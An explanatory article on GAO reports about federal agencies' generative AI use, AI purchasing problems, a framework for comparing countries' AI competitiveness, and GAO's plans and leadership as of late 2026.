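In July 2025 GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of generative AI in the federal government that Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey had requested. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio, video or other content in response to a prompt. Wright signed the report with Kevin Walsh, a director in GAO's Information Technology and Cybersecurity team.

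GAO chose 12 agencies that had publicly reported using or planning to use generative AI. It interviewed agency officials or collected their written views, and it analyzed the AI use case inventories of 11 of the agencies. The twelfth, the Defense Department, is exempt from the inventory requirement. An AI use case is a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI. A December 2020 executive order first directed agencies to list their use cases, including planned ones, and a 2022 law, the Advancing American AI Act, required the lists by law.

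The inventories did not reliably mark which entries were generative AI. GAO's staff used the entries' names and summaries to identify the likely ones, then asked each agency to correct the selection. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did not reply in time, so its figure is GAO's estimate.

### What the counts measure

| Use cases at the 11 agencies | 2023 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
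| Generative AI | 32 | 282 | 250 |
| Other AI | 539 | 828 | 289 |
| Total | 571 | 1,110 | 539 |

Generative AI grew from about 6 percent of all cases to 25 percent and accounts for 250 of the 539 added cases (46 percent). Other kinds of AI, such as software that classifies images or predicts outcomes, added slightly more cases, but from a much larger base.

Some of the change comes from how agencies count. Officials at NASA and the Energy Department said their totals fell because the 2024 instructions clarified what counted as research and development. GAO also found duplicate entries and empty fields. In December 2023 it had recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories. Nine of them were in this review, and none had satisfied GAO by July 2025. GAO judged the data good enough for a general overview, which seems right. Duplicates are unlikely to explain a ninefold rise, but better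 reporting could explain part of it.

Every entry counts once in the totals, regardless of its risk or how much it is used. An assistant that helps programmers write code, listed by Customs and Border Protection, counts the same as a VA project to automate medical imaging tasks and draft diagnostic summaries, where a mistake could affect a patient's treatment. A chatbot open to an entire department also counts the same as a tool that three analysts are trying out.

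Of the 282 generative AI use cases, 84 (30 percent) were at the "initiated" stage, meaning an agency had written down a need and a purpose, and another 75 were in acquisition or development. More than half had therefore not reached testing, and the remaining 123 included some that agencies had retired or were retiring. The initiated stage was the largest single group, but Nextgov's *Agency AI use doubled in 2024, GAO finds* wrongly reported that it held a majority of use cases. GAO also found that 61 percent of the generative AI use cases supported internal work such as writing, searching for information and summarizing reports, but the article applied that figure to all AI.

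Three agencies accounted for more than 60 percent of the 1,110 entries: the Department of Health and Human Services with 271, VA with 229 and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) with 183. Nextgov put the government-wide total in late 2024 at more than 1,700 use cases in 37 agencies.

Agencies have since had to report for 2025, and the Small Business Administration's first public inventory, released on March 12, 2026, shows that such lists can be misleading. All seven entries had operational dates in 2025, yet officials said they were at an early stage and had no end users, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*. The agency had published nothing for 2021 through 2023 because officials, who had not asked about AI outside the chief information officer's department, believed they had none to report. In fact, the agency was using machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic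 loans.

### Obstacles and the 2025 change of rules

Officials described these obstacles to using generative AI:

| Obstacle | Agencies citing it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Existing federal policy | 10 |
| Access to computing and other technical resources | 8 |
| Funding | 7 |
| Hiring and training staff | 6 |
| Keeping rules on appropriate use up to date | 6 |
| Biased or false output | 5 |
| Data security requirements that limit research | 5 |

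The ten agencies in the first row said that federal policy might not account for generative AI or could hinder its use. They were referring to AI policy and to rules on cybersecurity, privacy and technology purchases. VA officials, for example, said privacy policy could stop them from sharing information with other agencies. GAO collected these views and looked for support in published research, but it did not count how many projects the rules had delayed or stopped.

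A rule described as an obstacle may still be a good one. Defense officials worried that a model could combine unclassified facts from its training data and produce classified information. All 12 agencies had set their own limits on generative AI. DHS and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, let staff use commercial tools only with public information.

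The rules also changed during GAO's review. When it began in June 2024, agencies were following an October 2023 executive order and a March 2024 OMB memorandum on AI. OMB added a second memorandum, on buying AI, that September. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, and OMB replaced both memoranda on April 3.

OMB's new memorandum on AI use, M-25-21, tells agencies to speed up adoption and to write a policy on generative AI. They must still update their inventories at least once a year. The memorandum also sets stricter requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to public services, health or safety. An agency must assess the impact of such a system before deploying it and follow minimum practices for managing its risks. The agency's chief AI officer can waive particular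 practices but must justify each waiver in writing and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

Those assessments and waivers should eventually be a better guide to risk than the number of entries. GAO published its report less than four months after the memorandum, too early to judge how well agencies were following it, though all 12 said they were working on it. The report makes no recommendations. Ten agencies had no comments on the draft, and OMB did not respond to GAO's request for comments.

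Wright discussed the findings with Francis Rose on Fed Gov Today that August. According to the description of the episode, *From 32 to 282* (2025), she talked about why agencies must tie their use of AI to their missions and why legal, privacy, procurement and technical staff all need a say in governing it. This is closer to advice than anything in the report, although the "must" may be the producers' wording. It was largely in line with official policy, since OMB's April memorandum on buying AI had already told agencies to involve that range of staff.

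### How agencies buy AI

More than half of the 12 agencies in the 2025 review were mainly buying generative AI instead of building it. Wright's next AI report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, examined such purchases. GAO published it on April 13, 2026, and Wright signed it with William Russell, a director in GAO's Contracting and National Security Acquisitions team.

The team studied 13 AI acquisitions in depth: four each at the Defense Department and DHS, three at VA and two at GSA. It also read 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025. GAO picked the cases for variety, so the problems it found are examples and can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur.

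Some purchases were agency-directed, meaning the agency decided what it needed and then looked for a supplier. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, bought generative AI this way to help communities draft plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. Others were vendor-driven, as when GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for.

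Planning a purchase gives an agency time to write AI terms into the contract, but it is slow. VA leaders said that a contract under the standard federal purchasing rules can take two years to award. An agency can get new features much sooner through a vendor's offer, but a contract without AI terms leaves the agency exposed to rising costs or to "model drift", in which a system becomes less reliable over time.

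Using an existing contract does not fully solve this problem. FEMA did so for its planning tool because a new contract would have missed key deadlines, but its officials could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The Defense Department can also use "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from the standard purchasing rules. These agreements can attract firms that avoid government work, but they risk reducing transparency and accountability. In July 2025 the department signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with four leading AI companies. GAO concluded that it was too soon to tell which approaches worked best.

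GAO grouped agencies' difficulties into six areas, and officials at all five agencies it interviewed (the four above and the Commerce Department) confirmed each one. That unanimity is a little less impressive than it sounds, because GAO started with problems that most of the agencies had raised and then asked the rest about them. The individual cases are more informative:

- **Expertise:** VA officials working on benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts.
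- **Data rights:** FEMA could not share a damage assessment model's results with state and federal partners because it had not secured the rights when it awarded the contract.
- **Speed:** Army officials said that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not suit AI.
- **Requirements:** early contracts for Maven, a military system that analyzes imagery to find potential targets for people to assess, lacked clear requirements, so officials could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables.
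- **Testing:** officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that no well-defined, universal tests for AI yet existed.
- **Price:** the Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software for about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million annually.

Some programs had found partial solutions. Maven's managers began giving several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments. GSA runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots. GSA chose to pay by usage because it expected that most employees would not use the tools enough to justify individual licenses.

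### Lessons that nobody wrote down

OMB's memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, says agencies should share knowledge, including useful contract language, through an online repository built by GSA. GAO found that none of the four purchasing agencies, including GSA, required staff to consistently record lessons from AI purchases.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tried a system called SoKat, which searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking so that crisis staff could step in. VA dropped it in January 2023, before full use, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Officials kept no record of what they had learned, though VA had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

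FEMA's damage assessment model had trouble telling different types of homes apart, and officials expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, and other FEMA staff using the same contract might not have known about the weakness. By February 2026, DHS officials said FEMA had retired the model and the planning tool. Two of the four DHS purchases in the sample had therefore ended before GAO published its report, which strengthens the case for keeping records.

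GAO recommended that each of the four agencies change its policies to require staff to collect lessons systematically and submit them to the repository. All four agencies agreed, and DHS planned to update its guidance by July 2026. GAO still listed all four recommendations as open in July 2026.

The finding can be criticized for its timing because GAO assessed the policies in effect in September 2025, before OMB's December 29 deadline for agencies to bring them into line with its memorandum. Some agencies might have corrected their policies without prompting. But OMB had said in the memorandum only that agencies should share what they knew, and officials had told GAO that they were not collecting lessons because their own policies did not require it.

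The remedy is cheap and sensible but modest. Better records could help a buyer ask for the right data rights or avoid a bad pricing model. But agencies would still lack data scientists, and staff would still have to read and use the records.

### A method for comparing countries

On May 21, 2026, GAO published a framework for assessing how the United States compares with other countries in AI. Wright signed it with Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist. Four senators, two from each party, had requested it: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Chuck Schumer and Todd Young.

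GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a method for analysts inside and outside government. It does not rank any countries. GAO sorts the factors that affect competitiveness into four "pillars": science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. Each pillar has narrower parts, such as research, the workforce, regulation or investment. Analysts then follow four steps:

1. Choose the outcome that policymakers care about, such as higher productivity, better health or stronger national security.
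2. Pick the relevant parts of the pillars and find indicators for them.
3. Collect and analyze the data.
4. Develop policy options and present the results.

In the second step, analysts separate "drivers", which help cause an outcome, from "signals", which show progress toward it. Spending on research is a driver of AI development, while patents and published papers are signals. The distinction matters for policy because a government could increase the number of patents without improving the underlying research.

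GAO surveyed 57 experts on which factors matter most for developing and deploying AI. For development, they overwhelmingly put research first, followed by data. Their answers were more evenly spread for deployment, or putting AI to practical use, so a country could do well at development and poorly at deployment, or the reverse.

GAO counts a country as competitive if it performs as well as or better than others toward a chosen outcome. Two teams could therefore follow the framework properly and still rank countries differently because they chose different goals. In GAO's example, policymakers want to help companies export AI, so analysts compare countries' ability to influence global technical standards. A team interested in health care would need other indicators. This flexibility makes the framework useful to many committees. It also lets analysts choose a goal that makes their own country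 look good, although stating the goal at the start at least makes that choice visible.

Under the framework, analysts should also consider the harm that more AI could do even if the country is winning. GAO's examples are job losses, cyberattacks on AI systems and rising electricity use. GAO cites an estimate that data centers could consume up to 9 percent of US electricity by 2030.

### Which director did what

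Wright shared responsibility for each of these three reports with an official whose expertise complemented hers. Her team led the first, according to *Generative AI*, a project listing from EPTA, a European network of parliamentary technology offices.

| Work | GAO contact |
|---|---|
| Generative AI in agencies, July 2025 | Wright and Kevin Walsh |
| Testimony on AI at VA, September 2025 | Carol Harris |
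| AI purchases, April 2026 | Wright and William Russell |
| AI in small business programs, May 2026 | Courtney LaFountain |
| Competitiveness framework, May 2026 | Wright and Sterling Thomas |

Harris (2025), a director in Walsh's team, gave the September 2025 testimony, *Veterans Affairs*, before the House Veterans' Affairs subcommittee. This testimony is the easiest to credit to Wright by mistake, since part of it summarized Wright's report with Walsh. Harris combined the generative AI findings with GAO's older work on VA's computer systems. VA had yet to carry out 26 recommendations on managing its technology and one on its AI inventory, according to GAO's *Veterans Affairs* (2025).

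LaFountain's report also considers how AI could help run the SBIR and STTR research programs, whose security checks Wright has reviewed. One agency already used an AI tool to look for undisclosed foreign connections that would make an applicant ineligible. Experts on GAO's panel warned that AI could misjudge proposals or expose companies' confidential research.

Wright does not appear to have testified on generative AI. Her four known hearings were in 2021 and 2022, before the late 2022 release of public tools that brought the technology into wide use.

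### GAO's plans through 2032

GAO released its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 on October 16, 2026. According to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026), the plan commits GAO to assessing how the government uses and oversees AI, including the risks, international competitiveness and whether AI rules work. The assessments of risks and competitiveness continue work that Wright has already done. Assessing whether the rules work would go further than her 2025 report, which described OMB's new rules but didn't test them. Another goal covers national security, including autonomous systems and attacks by adversaries using AI.

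GAO also plans to make it easier to hire specialists in AI, data science and cybersecurity. Its information technology unit has lost many staff, Will reported. Congressional committees, through their requests, will still largely decide which of these goals lead to audits.

A new head may also affect how GAO pursues the plan, which it issued under an acting comptroller general, Orice Williams Brown. In November, President Trump chose Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director, for the 15-year post (Heckman, 2026, *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*). If the Senate confirms him, Ueland will move from a senior role at the office that writes the government's AI rules to lead the agency that checks how well they work. At his hearing on November 19, he promised to be impartial (Bracken, 2026, *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*). Democrats questioned his independence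 and pointed to his ties to Russell Vought, who has said that GAO "shouldn't exist".
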